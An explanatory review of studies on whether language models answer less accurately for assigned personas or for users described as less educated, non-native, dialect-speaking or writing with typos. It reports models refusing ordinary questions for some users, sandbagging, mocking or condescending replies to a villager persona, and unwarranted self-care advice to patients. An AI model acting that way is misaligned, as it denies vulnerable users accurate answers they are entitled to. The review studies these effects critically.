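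Many of the errors were refusals. In one, the model wrote that as a physically disabled person it could not do legal research. Refusals made up 58% of the errors for that role, but less than 11% for roles based on politics, race or gender. Gupta and colleagues also compared pairs of roles using only the questions the model had answered in both. Gaps remained. The largest they mention was in college maths, where the model's accuracy was 39% lower in relative terms as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter. The maths set has only 99 questions, so the exact figure is uncertain.

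Disabled people do not write that their disability prevents them from doing sums, so if the model were predicting what such writers say, the role should hardly have changed its answers. Stereotyped characters in the training text could explain the loss of accuracy, and so could the instructions in the prompt. All three prompts added instructions to a statement of the role such as "You are a physically-disabled person." One said that responses should closely mirror the person's "knowledge and abilities", and the other two told the model to stay true to the identity. The size of the loss varied considerably with the wording.

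Gupta and colleagues tried to reverse the loss of accuracy by telling the model not to refuse, not to rely on stereotypes, or to treat the role as being as competent as any human, but none of these instructions helped much. Adding a relevant profession to the role did help, as with "a physically disabled historian" for history questions. An expert label may therefore be more useful for offsetting a role that lowers accuracy than for raising accuracy above that of a model with no role.

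The losses varied between models. GPT-4-Turbo differed significantly from its "Human" score in five of the 12 roles tested, mostly by small amounts. A later version of GPT-3.5 did significantly worse than its own "Human" score in all 12. All of these models date from 2023, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Playing a weak student

Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) make the clearest comparison between high and low ability in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* They gave seven models 100 school maths problems, three times each, in the role of a strong or a weak middle-school student. In a further condition, models reviewed their first answer and revised it to fit the role better.

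| Model | No role | Strong student | Weak student | Weak student, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.0% | 78.0% | 46.3% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.6% | 94.0% | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 97.7% | 74.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.7% | 78.7% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 96.6% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 97.0% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| o1 | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

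Before any revision, the strong role changed accuracy by −1.3 to +3.0 points, and the weak role changed it by 0 to −28.7 points. Senthil Kumar and colleagues stress how often models failed to play the weak student and write that most lost less than 5%, but in their results only three of the seven models lost that little.

Part of the asymmetry comes from the test, since a model that already gets 99% right has almost no room to improve. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 both had plenty of room, but only Llama lost much more than it gained. It gained 3.0 points when playing a strong student and lost 28.7 when playing a weak one, whereas GPT-3.5 gained 2.0 and lost 1.7.

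The prompt for the weak role also specified much more than an identity. When Senthil Kumar and colleagues first tried a single sentence about below-average or above-average ability, the outputs were identical. They then wrote a detailed list of difficulties, told the model to make realistic mistakes, and asked it to label each mistake with a comment. In one response, the student counts on fingers, gets frustrated and gives a father's age as 44, when the answer is 45. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, imitated a weak student's hesitant style but still reached the right answer.

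Adding a worked example by a weak student, with a wrong answer, lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 79.3% to 68.6% but raised Claude's from 74.0% to 93.3% and GPT-4o's from 79.3% to 88.0%. The increases are surprising because the example should be a further sign of an unreliable writer. One possible reason is that a single demonstration draws the model's attention to the style and away from the list of errors to make.

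How well a student role works also depends on the model. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, describe an earlier experiment in which Benedetto and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer questions from three exams as students at five levels. Its accuracy generally rose with the level on all three, but the same prompt didn't work well on a later version of GPT-3.5 or on GPT-4. In their own study, Wang, Jiao and colleagues asked models to predict how hard questions were for real students. When given the role of a weak student, GPT-4.1 identified hard questions much better but easy ones worse. Overall, the roles had mixed and limited effects, which suggests that a short label doesn't reliably draw out whatever a model represents about weaker students.

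### Why losses could exceed gains

The mixture formula offers one reason why an expert role could raise accuracy only slightly while an ignorant one lowers it a lot. In the first worked example, reliable writers were right 90% of the time and careless writers 40%, and the model gave them equal weight. An instruction-tuned model has trained on good answers, so suppose it already gives reliable writers a weight of 95%. Its accuracy is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 87.5%.

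The odds in favor of a reliable writer start at 19 to 1. An expert cue with a strength of 4 to 1 raises them to 76 to 1, which gives an accuracy of 89.4%. An equally strong cue for a careless writer lowers them to 4.75 to 1, which gives 81.3%. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for cues of different strengths.

| Strength of the cue | Toward a reliable writer | Toward a careless writer |
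|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| 4 to 1 | +1.9 | −6.2 |
| 100 to 1 | +2.5 | −39.5 |

Even certainty that the writer is reliable can add only 2.5 points, because the model's accuracy is already close to its 90% maximum. Certainty that the writer is unreliable can lower accuracy much more, because the minimum is 40%. This asymmetry nearly disappears for weak cues, and it would vanish if the starting weights were equal, as in the first worked example.

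Llama-3.1-8B's results as a student look like the bottom row, and GPT-3.5's look more like the top one. The 95% weight is an assumption that nobody has measured in these models. The formula also doesn't account for roles that help by prompting a model to reason. This effect probably explains why GPT-3.5 gained more on the AQuA algebra problems as a maths teacher than it lost as a beginner.

### Other explanations, and how to separate them

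A claim of expertise may be weak evidence of expertise. A detailed description of someone who struggles with fractions may be stronger evidence of low ability, since few people pretend to be bad at maths. An expert role would then act like the 1.2-to-1 cue in the table, and a weak student's role like a much stronger cue. The student role would lower accuracy more than the expert role raised it, even if the model were far below its maximum accuracy.

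Another possibility is that any added text distracts the model and makes it slightly less accurate. Expert roles would then have a small benefit that offsets some of this loss, while names and colours would have none. This fits much of what Luz de Araujo and colleagues found, but it doesn't explain why accuracy rose with education in some models, because the education roles differ by only a word or two.

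The model may instead be obeying an instruction to act ignorant. This is the most natural reading of the weak-student experiment, in which the researchers explicitly asked for mistakes and found that a one-sentence role had no effect. Obedience could also explain some of the losses in *Bias Runs Deep*. If it explained all of them, telling the model to treat the role as fully competent should have restored its accuracy, but it didn't. However, the prompt in that test still contained the original instruction to stay in character, so the result isn't conclusive.

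Several experiments could separate these explanations:

- Replace the claim of expertise with a sample of real expert writing that doesn't help with the question. If claims are merely weak evidence, the sample should improve accuracy noticeably. If the model already assumes a reliable writer, even a convincing sample should add very little.
- Repeat the comparison on a base model, which should start with more even weights. Strong cues should then produce gains and losses of similar size, while a bare claim of expertise should still do little.
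- Compare each role with neutral text of the same length, to measure how much of the loss is distraction.
- Describe a weak student without asking for mistakes, then add an instruction to answer correctly anyway. Accuracy that recovers fully would point to obedience.

A model's wrong answers could also help show whether it is predicting what a weak student would write or only following an instruction to fail. If it is predicting, it should make the mistakes that weak students commonly make, such as adding the denominators of two fractions. If it is only following the instruction, it could make any kind of error, and answering 44 instead of 45 looks more like this. Exam boards record which wrong options students choose at each level of ability, so researchers could check whether a model in a weak student's role chooses the same ones.

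## Do models answer less accurately when the user is described as less educated or a non-native speaker?

A user who tells a model to play a weak student is arguably asking for wrong answers, but a user who mentions leaving school early or growing up speaking Russian is not. Chatbots often receive such personal details, both from users who introduce themselves and from memory features that carry facts about a user between conversations.

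Perez and colleagues ran the first well-known test in 2022. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), they generated profiles of "very educated" and "very uneducated" users, combined them with TruthfulQA questions, and found lower accuracy for the uneducated users, an effect they called sandbagging. Later researchers pointed out that the test covered one set of questions and no publicly available model, and that Perez and colleagues didn't report how accurate the models were without a profile. The difference could therefore reflect better answers for educated users, worse answers for uneducated ones, or both. Perez and colleagues also left out details of the set-up needed to repeat the test exactly, according to *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*

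### A biography before each question

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) ran a broader test on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. The paper was first released as a preprint, and Poole-Dayan presented it at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in January 2026, according to *Study*, an article from the university's own MIT News. Newer models had replaced all three tested models by then.

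Each prompt was a multiple-choice question, preceded by a short first-person biography except in the control condition. The researchers used all 817 TruthfulQA questions and 1,000 from SciQ, a collection of science exam questions. They marked each response as correct, incorrect or, if the model chose none of the options, refused. A refusal lowers accuracy as much as a wrong answer does.

The main experiment used four user descriptions that combined more or less education with stronger or weaker English. The two highly educated users are Dr. Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard doctorate, and Dr. Anika Patel, an astrophysicist from Mumbai whose English is "not so perfect". The two less educated users are Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'", and Alexei, from a Russian village, who had little schooling and speaks English, but "not fancy".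 Jimmy and Alexei also both like fishing and fixing old cars.

On TruthfulQA, GPT-4, Claude and Llama were all significantly less accurate for the less educated users than in the control condition, and for the non-native speakers (p < 0.05). On SciQ, Claude did worse for the less educated users (p < 0.01), while GPT-4's small losses weren't significant. Claude and Llama also did worse on SciQ for the non-native speakers, though the threshold for significance here was 10%. The largest drop was for the user who was both less educated and a non-native speaker.

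The biographies both describe the user's limited English and are written in it, so they also give the model a sample of the user's writing. The question that follows is in standard English. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tests something different, because it varies the English of the request itself.

### Changing only the education

In a further experiment, Poole-Dayan and colleagues wrote biographies for two pairs of users, one pair from the United States and the other from Iran. The users in each pair differed only in education. They had the same hobbies and interests, and their biographies had very similar wording. The table gives accuracy in percent.

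| Model and test | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
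| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

The effect differed greatly among the three models. Claude was about 2.4 points less accurate for the less educated American than for the more educated one on both tests. Its accuracy differed between the two Iranians by 11 points on TruthfulQA and more than 25 on SciQ. GPT-4's accuracy never differed by more than 0.9 points within a pair, and none of its scores differed significantly from the control.

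Llama's results show no consistent effect of education. On SciQ, it did better for the less educated American than for the more educated one, but the reverse was true for the Iranians. All four biographies lowered its SciQ accuracy by at least 11 points, and the second-worst result was for the more educated American. In another experiment, biographies based on real PhD students' biographies left its SciQ accuracy at 89% to 91%, about the same as with no biography. Something other than education in the text of the four biographies must have caused most of Llama's drop in accuracy.

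### Country and education together

Poole-Dayan and colleagues took the PhD students' biographies from university websites and changed the names, countries and institutions to describe a man and a woman from each of the United States, Iran and China. Claude's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 78.2% with no biography to 75.8% for the Iranian man and 72.3% for the Iranian woman, but rose to 82.2% for the Chinese man and 81.0% for the Chinese woman, so being foreign did not by itself lower Claude's accuracy. GPT-4 and Llama treated the three countries much the same.

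The researchers also created six less educated users from the same countries. They couldn't find suitable biographies online, so they had a language model write some and then edited them. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed compared with no biography, averaged over the man and the woman.

| Model and test | US | Iran | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | −2.5 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
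| GPT-4, SciQ | −2.3 | −2.8 | −2.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | −3.6 | −4.6 | −5.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | −3.7 | −15.7 | −11.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | −1.1 | +4.2 | +3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | −13.3 | −13.0 | −14.8 |

For Claude, the combination of little education and a foreign background lowered accuracy much more than either alone, at least on science questions. GPT-4 had statistically significant losses of two to three points on SciQ for less educated users from every country. Those losses could come from other differences between these users' biographies and those of the PhD students, because GPT-4 lost almost nothing in the matched pairs, where the researchers controlled the wording more closely.

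### Wrong answers and refusals

Claude refused 10.9% of questions when the user was described as foreign and less educated, compared with 3.61% when no biography was given. It refused 3.0% for less educated Americans and 3.8% for highly educated foreigners. GPT-4 refused at most 0.2% of questions for any group, and Llama at most 2%, so their drops in accuracy come almost entirely from wrong answers.

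Claude's loss of accuracy can be roughly divided into wrong answers and refusals. Averaged over both tests and the biographies in the two tables above, its accuracy was 3.7 points lower for less educated Americans than with no biography. Refusals fell by 0.6 points, so wrong answers rose by about 4.3 points. For less educated foreigners, accuracy was 11.2 points lower and refusals rose by 7.3 points, so wrong answers rose by about 3.9 points. Claude thus made about the same number of extra mistakes for both groups, and refusals account for nearly all of the additional loss for foreigners. These figures are approximate because the refusal rates also cover biographies from the main experiment.

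In many of its refusals, Claude seems to have treated the topic as unsafe for that particular user. When given no user biography, it correctly answered a SciQ question about which bombs release more of their energy as heat than conventional ones (nuclear bombs), but it told a less educated Russian user that it couldn't discuss explosives and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. For less educated users from Iran or Russia, it also declined some questions on anatomy, women's health, drugs, Judaism and the September 11 attacks. In other cases, it wrote that a question was too technical given the user's experience of life in a small village.

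The researchers read the refusals and found condescending, patronizing or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users. The figure was below 1% for highly educated users and for the other two models. If the same percentage applied to refusals to less educated foreigners, about 5% of all their questions would have received such a reply.

Some of the published examples of condescending language contain an answer. In one, Claude addresses the user, Alexei, by name, imitates a Russian accent and correctly tells him that the diagram is a bar graph. If replies like this were counted as refusals because they didn't select an option in the required format, the refusal rate includes some correct answers.

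In other examples, Claude wrote as if it were the user. When asked how to invest and be sure of beating inflation, it replied in broken English that people in "my village" don't worry about such complicated matters. A first-person biography followed by a question looks much like the start of a text by that person, and a model that continues it in the same voice has treated the described user as the implied writer. A model that judged that an uneducated person should receive a simpler or less accurate answer would also score lower, but for a different reason.

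### Few biographies and many comparisons

Because the study used only a few biographies for each type of user, the details of each biography can have a large effect on the results. Claude's SciQ accuracy for a less educated Iranian was 69.3% with the matched biography, but about 80% with the two biographies in the country experiment. This gap of more than 10 points is larger than most of the effects the study attributes to education. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that language models tend to exaggerate when portraying people, and that using generated biographies may have inflated the results.

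The two appendix experiments on country and the one on matched education contain 96 comparisons with the control. If biographies had no effect, about 10 of these would still be significant at the 10% level by chance. Many more than 10 were significant, often at the 1% level, and chance can't explain a fall of 15 or 26 points. But chance could explain some of the smaller differences, especially those significant only at the 10% level.

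Repeated runs may also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The main results cover four runs of the same questions. Repeating a question tests whether the answer is stable, but it doesn't increase the number of different questions tested. If the significance tests counted the runs as independent, their p-values are too low.

The paper reports that Claude was significantly less accurate for less educated women than for less educated men on both tests (p < 0.005), although the men's and women's biographies differed only in the name. This result is hard to reproduce from the published figures. On SciQ, the averages differ by 0.8 points. With 3,000 answers for each sex, the standard error of that difference is about 0.9 points, so a simple comparison would not find it significant.

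The study also looked separately at the 437 TruthfulQA questions that Lin and colleagues had selected as hard for GPT-3. GPT-4 and Llama did significantly worse for less educated users on these questions but not on the other 380, while Claude's results were similar for both sets. The GPT-4 and Llama results would fit the idea that cues about the user matter most where a popular myth competes with the truth. However, a significant result on one set of questions and a non-significant one on the other doesn't prove that the two sets differ.

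### A replication on reasoning questions

The same year, *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* repeated the 2022 test with different questions and found no significant effect. It tested six models, including Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues also used. The questions covered common sense, arithmetic, science, multi-step reasoning and puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Because existing tests contain many faulty questions, the researchers selected 150 sound ones from each of five sets, 750 in total.

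One of the highly educated users was Dr. Linda Johnson, a molecular biologist from Austin who studied at Stanford. One of the less educated users was Leroy Jackson from Memphis, who left school after third grade and likes barbecuing and playing the harmonica. Average accuracy was about one point lower with either kind of biography than with none (p = 0.20 for high education and 0.27 for low education), and 0.1 points higher for the less educated users than for the highly educated ones.

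A model could adopt a user's manner and still answer correctly. When Leroy asked which of several American states comes first alphabetically, Llama 3 8B began its reply with "Shucks!" and called itself a simple fella from Memphis, then correctly answered Alabama.

A non-significant result is informative only if the test could have detected an effect of a realistic size. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is

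SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model gets 75% of 750 questions right, the standard error of its score is √(0.75 × 0.25/750), or about 1.6 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is √2 times as large, about 2.2 points. A difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error, which is about 4.4 points. If the true difference were exactly that size, the test would miss it about half the time. The true difference would have to be about 6.3 points for the test to detect it four times out of five.

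Pooling the six models gives 4,500 answers in each condition and lowers the threshold to about 1.8 points. That assumes the models' answers are independent, which isn't quite true because all six models answered the same questions. Pooling also hides effects that occur in only one model. If describing the user as less educated lowered Claude's accuracy by four points and didn't affect the other five models, the average drop would be 0.7 points.

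Each model answered every question both with and without a biography, so McNemar's test would have been more sensitive. It counts only the questions on which the answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Suppose adding a biography caused such a change on 10% of the 750 questions, or 75 of them. The difference in accuracy would then have a standard error of √75/750, about 1.2 points, and the threshold for significance would fall to about 2.3 points.

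### Why the two studies could disagree

The studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. The replication varied education but not English proficiency, so it did not test a user like Alexei. In the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, Claude's largest losses were for less educated foreigners. For less educated Americans, it lost 3.7 points on average, and a test with 750 questions per model would probably miss a loss of that size.

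The questions differ too. Cues about the writer should matter most on topics where many people repeat a myth, like those in TruthfulQA, and less on a question such as which state comes first in the alphabet, about which few people hold a mistaken belief. The replication also used greedy decoding, so a weak cue was unlikely to change the answer to an easy question.

However, this explanation works better for TruthfulQA than for SciQ. Claude's and Llama's largest losses were on ordinary science questions, which the replication also included. The replication's six models lost an average of one point, so it is unlikely that any of them lost as much as Llama's 13 points on SciQ. The other five would have had to gain more than a point each, on average, to produce that result.

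The answer format may explain part of this. Poole-Dayan and colleagues told the models to reply with only one of the options, while the replication let them work through the question before giving a final answer. A model that first lists the states and puts them in order is less likely to be misled by a biography. Rerunning SciQ with the same biographies, but letting the models reason before answering, would test this directly.

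### Beginners, credulous readers and shipbrokers

Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, tested a wider range of described users on factual questions. They used six models, including Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and five sets of questions:

- TriviaQA, ordinary trivia
- SimpleQA, short questions about obscure facts
- PubMedQA, yes, no or maybe questions about biomedical research
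- GPQA, graduate-level multiple-choice science
- TabFact, statements to check against a table

They removed questions whose answer might be a matter of opinion. By default, they used a system prompt to tell the model to act as an objective assistant and answer accurately. The descriptions varied only the kind of person asking and, unlike Alexei's biography, did not imitate how that person writes.

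Two of their comparisons varied traits close to education. One varied the user's reading level from foundational (such as "a young student who likes learning about famous doctors") to advanced. The other varied the user's authority on the subject from low (such as a high-school student) to high (such as a published specialist). For three versions of Claude, the table shows accuracy for the user at the bottom of each scale minus accuracy for the user at the top, in percentage points.

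| Questions | Reading level: 3 Sonnet | Reading level: 3.5 Haiku | Reading level: 3.5 Sonnet | Authority: 3 Sonnet | Authority: 3.5 Haiku | Authority: 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | −2.1 | +0.4 | −1.4 | +2.0 | +0.5 | +2.6 |
| PubMedQA | −9.8 | +0.6 | −1.1 | +4.6 | −2.1 | +1.4 |
| GPQA | −3.4 | +0.5 | −5.2 | −4.8 | −3.0 | +0.5 |
| TabFact | −0.4 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −1.5 | +0.8 | +1.3 |
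| TriviaQA | −1.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +2.0 | +1.1 | −0.1 |

A low reading level significantly reduced accuracy in three of the 15 comparisons: 3 Sonnet on SimpleQA and PubMedQA, and 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA. Akpinar and colleagues report that the Sonnet models often gave these users wrong answers or directed them to simpler material. Low authority made a significant difference in four comparisons, all with 3 Sonnet, but in three of them the beginner got the more accurate answers. These results don't support the claim that models generally answer less accurately for users who know less. They also come from descriptions of children and school students, for whom a model might simplify an answer more readily than for an adult who left school early.

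Describing a user whose interests were unrelated to the question had a larger effect. With such a user, such as an aspiring shipbroker, 3 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 40.2% to 18.1% on PubMedQA and from 87.6% to 60.0% on TriviaQA. A user with a professional interest in the subject raised its PubMedQA accuracy to 47.6%. Newer models were more stable. On TriviaQA, 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.8% without a described user and 92.3% with an unrelated one, though it still lost nine points on PubMedQA.

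Akpinar and colleagues analyzed 2,000 questions that a model answered correctly in one condition and incorrectly in the other. In 868 cases, the model claimed not to know the answer when the user had no connection to the topic. In 206, it refused to answer because the question seemed unrelated to the user. For example, it told a professional swimmer that the inventor of the hovercraft had nothing to do with swimming. In 35 cases, it answered as if it were the user, as Claude 3 Opus did with the villager. A response could belong to more than one group.

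The results for Jimmy and Alexei may therefore reflect a mismatch between their biographies and the questions, as well as their lack of schooling. Their biographies are about fishing, old cars, and folk music or whittling, while SciQ has questions about eggs, bombs and chemistry. When Claude 3 Opus declined to tell a less educated user about ovulation, it said that the question wasn't related to the topics the user had mentioned. The mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because the users in each matched pair had the same hobbies and Claude still did much worse for the less educated Iranian than for the educated one.

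The results for credulous users are another reason not to assume that every drop in accuracy reflects a judgement about the user's intelligence. With a user who accepts claims without checking them, 3 Sonnet's TriviaQA accuracy fell to 49.4%, and its answers often included lectures about critical thinking. But 3.5 Sonnet's SimpleQA accuracy fell from 31.5% to 14.5% with credulous users and to 16.0% with skeptical users, who demanded primary sources before accepting any claim.

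A system prompt instructing models to be objective reduced the effect of user descriptions in some models. Without the prompt, descriptions unrelated to the question changed 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on SimpleQA by 22% in relative terms, compared with only 0.3% with it. For the older 3 Sonnet, the change shrank from 89% to 58%. The system prompt used by Poole-Dayan and colleagues controlled only the form of the answer and did not tell the models to disregard the biography.

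### Users who are also wrong

Kelley and Riedl (2026) ran the most recent of these tests on questions with a known answer, in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. Most of the paper concerns advice and debate, where no answer is simply right. As a control, they also gave nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, 500 law questions and 499 philosophy questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

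The models first answered each question on its own. They then answered it again after the user claimed to strongly believe in a randomly chosen wrong option, with or without a description of the user. A language model had written 500 of these descriptions from random combinations of age, sex, education, employment, income, intelligence and personality.

The user's wrong belief lowered accuracy by an average of 14 points in philosophy and 15 in law, compared with 15 and 16 points when the user was also described. For most models, the description did not significantly change how often they agreed with the user's wrong answer. Mistral Small 3.2 agreed less often on the law questions when the user was described, 57.2% of the time compared with 67.8% without a description.

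So in these models, the user's beliefs affected accuracy far more than the user's identity. But the test can't rule out lower accuracy for less educated users, because every description came with a wrong belief and Kelley and Riedl didn't report results by education. They drew education at random from four levels, the lowest being high school. If a description lowered accuracy by four points for users at that level and had no effect for everyone else, the average loss would be one point, which is the loss they found. The description could equally have lowered accuracy by one point for every user, or had no effect.

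The newest models Kelley and Riedl tested date from 2025, and the other studies used older ones. *A Looming Replication Crisis* recommends testing a variety of models and recording their versions, because an effect in one generation may disappear in the next. The improvement from Claude 3 Sonnet to 3.5 Sonnet supports that advice. But Akpinar and colleagues didn't test less educated foreigners, so the improvement doesn't show that 2026 models treat these users equally.

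*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) guards against selecting results from many comparisons by registering its hypotheses before scoring any response. One hypothesis was that answer quality would change between lay and expert users. However, the study used only 142 factual questions. By the calculation above, if a single model answered 75% of them correctly in one condition, its accuracy in the other would have to differ by about 10 percentage points for an unpaired test to detect the difference.

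### Assistants that remember the user

Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that few people describe themselves before every question. The closest real equivalent, they say, is ChatGPT's memory, which stores details about a user and supplies them in later conversations. An assistant with memory might receive information about a user's schooling along with an unrelated question, possibly without the user knowing.

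Studies of personalized assistants mostly vary how much the assistant remembers or what the user prefers, rather than the user's education. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports that accuracy on factual questions fell substantially as more of a user's history went into the prompt. In simulations, a model playing a student also learned facts less accurately from personalized models than from standard ones. A method for keeping personal information from interfering with facts recovered an average of 7% of the students' accuracy. These losses don't depend on the user being uneducated, so a memory that mentions little schooling could lower accuracy simply by adding irrelevant history.

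*MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how assistants use their memories, counts it as a failure when remembered information about the user changes a factual conclusion, but allows memory to affect how the assistant presents an answer. This distinction is less clear when simplifying an answer means leaving something out.

*Remembered as Brief* (2026) tests whether stored user preferences cause an assistant to omit critical information, using 100 scenarios in which only the memory changes. In one condition, the assistant has a stored note that the user prefers short, simple answers. The researchers count the answers that leave out a critical item without telling the user, and they report that stored preferences cause such omissions. A multiple-choice test wouldn't detect this harm, because an answer can leave out a warning about a medicine and still contain nothing false.

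## Does the way a user writes change the accuracy of the answer?

A user's grammar, spelling and word choice can suggest where they come from and how much schooling they had, which few users state outright. To measure how the way a user writes affects accuracy, researchers reword a question without changing its meaning, then compare the answers. If accuracy drops, the model may have misinterpreted the question, or it may have interpreted it correctly but answered differently because of who seemed to be asking.

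### Questions in African American English

For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar and idioms, to rewrite 1,216 questions from seven existing tests of programming, maths, logic and planning. Other AAVE speakers checked that each rewritten question sounded natural, and people who don't speak AAVE checked that it kept the essential information. GPT-4o also flagged possible errors for a person to review. Versions that failed a check went back to the writers.

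In late 2024, the researchers gave both versions to 13 models. On average, the models solved 59.7% of the questions in Standard English and 52.9% in AAVE. Every model did worse with AAVE, and the drop was statistically significant for all except Llama-3-8B. The table shows results for five of the models, both with the question asked directly and with an added instruction to think step by step. OpenAI's o1-preview reasons step by step by default, so it has only one pair of results.

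| Model | Standard English, direct | AAVE, direct | Standard English, step by step | AAVE, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.2% | 86.6% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | 82.6% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4 | 67.8% | 61.2% | 70.6% | 59.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | 86.8% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.3% | 59.9% | 75.9% | 71.1% |

When asked directly in AAVE, GPT-4o lost 11.6 points, about 9.3 of them from the 240 planning questions, where its score fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. With the step-by-step instruction, it solved 66.2% of the same planning questions in AAVE, so it must have been able to understand many of the questions it had got wrong. The dialect may have changed how carefully it worked through them. This explanation doesn't hold for every model, since the step-by-step instruction made GPT-4's loss larger.

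Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, repeated the comparison on newer models, after correcting errors in the questions and converting the questions to multiple-choice. With step-by-step reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 91.1% in Standard English and 88.0% in AAVE, so it made about a third more mistakes in AAVE. This 3.1-point loss is only somewhat smaller than the 4.2 points GPT-4o lost with step-by-step reasoning. Across the eight models Yang tested this way, the loss ranged from 1.5 to 5.7 points.

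A test built on crude machine-made imitations of a dialect could easily underestimate the loss of accuracy for real speakers. Lin, Mao and colleagues also used a program to insert features of AAVE grammar into the Standard English questions. Accuracy fell further as the program added more features, but never by as much as with the speakers' own versions. The speakers had also changed idioms that the program's rules didn't cover, for example writing "wrap it up" where the original told the model to encode the answer. Imitations also vary in quality. Native speakers of six varieties of English preferred the dialogues from *DialectLLM* (2026) to those from an earlier system in about 99% of cases.

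### Native and non-native writers

*Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024) compared native English speakers with people who had learned English as a foreign language. The 124 participants wrote prompts for ten tasks, including multiple-choice questions, reviews and paraphrasing. They saw the instructions and the answer that the prompt should lead to, and filled in the missing text. The researchers then removed prompts that were off topic, gave away the answer or misunderstood the task, which left 12,519 prompts. Two valid prompts for the same answer could still differ in content, so this study controlled meaning less tightly than the AAVE test did.

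On tasks with one correct answer, the differences were small. GPT-4o was right 94% of the time for native speakers and 93% for non-native speakers, and Qwen1.5-7B 83% and 82%. Claude 3 Sonnet also did significantly better for native speakers, but its two scores both round to 87%. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku showed no significant difference. Most participants rated their English at one of the top two levels of the six-level European scale, so these results are weak evidence about people who struggle to write in English.

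When GPT-4o had to infer from a food review what rating the writer had in mind, it was right 84% of the time for non-native speakers and 77% for native speakers. It more often took native speakers' reviews to be more positive than they were. Reusens and colleagues suggest that this reflects a cultural difference in how people express opinions. If so, a seven-point gap can arise without the model treating either group differently.

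### Typing errors and tone in medical messages

For *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered messages by machine instead of asking patients to write them. They started with 61 questions about cancer and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out conditions specific to one sex. They used simple rules to add typing errors or extra spaces, or to change the capitalization. They used Llama-3-8B to swap or remove the patient's gender, or to rewrite the message in an uncertain or a "colorful", more dramatic tone, and reviewed its versions by hand.

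GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, answered each message three times. Llama-3-8B then classified the answers, including by whether they advised the patient to manage the problem at home. In a separate test, the four models diagnosed 1,333 cases, most of them based on medical exam questions. Clinicians had written the cases, so the researchers didn't vary the tone.

The table shows the average effect, in percentage points, of six alterations across the four models. The first two columns count only changes beyond those that occurred when a model answered the original message again.

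| Alteration | Advice on self-care changed | Wrongly switched to self-care | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | +7.0 | +1.8 | −7.0 |
| Extra spaces | +6.4 | +3.1 | −8.7 |
| All lower case | +6.0 | +4.6 | −7.7 |
| Gender swapped | +7.8 | +5.1 | −7.7 |
| Uncertain tone | +9.8 | +2.3 | – |
| Colorful tone | +12.9 | +5.9 | – |

Overall accuracy on the patients' messages did not change, so fewer mistakes of other kinds must have offset the additional wrong recommendations of self-care. Those recommendations could still be dangerous, because a patient who follows one may miss needed treatment.

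The assumption that an altered message means the same as the original is weakest for changes in tone. A patient who sounds unsure whether a pain has got worse gives a doctor less information than one who says plainly that it has, so some change in the advice could be reasonable.

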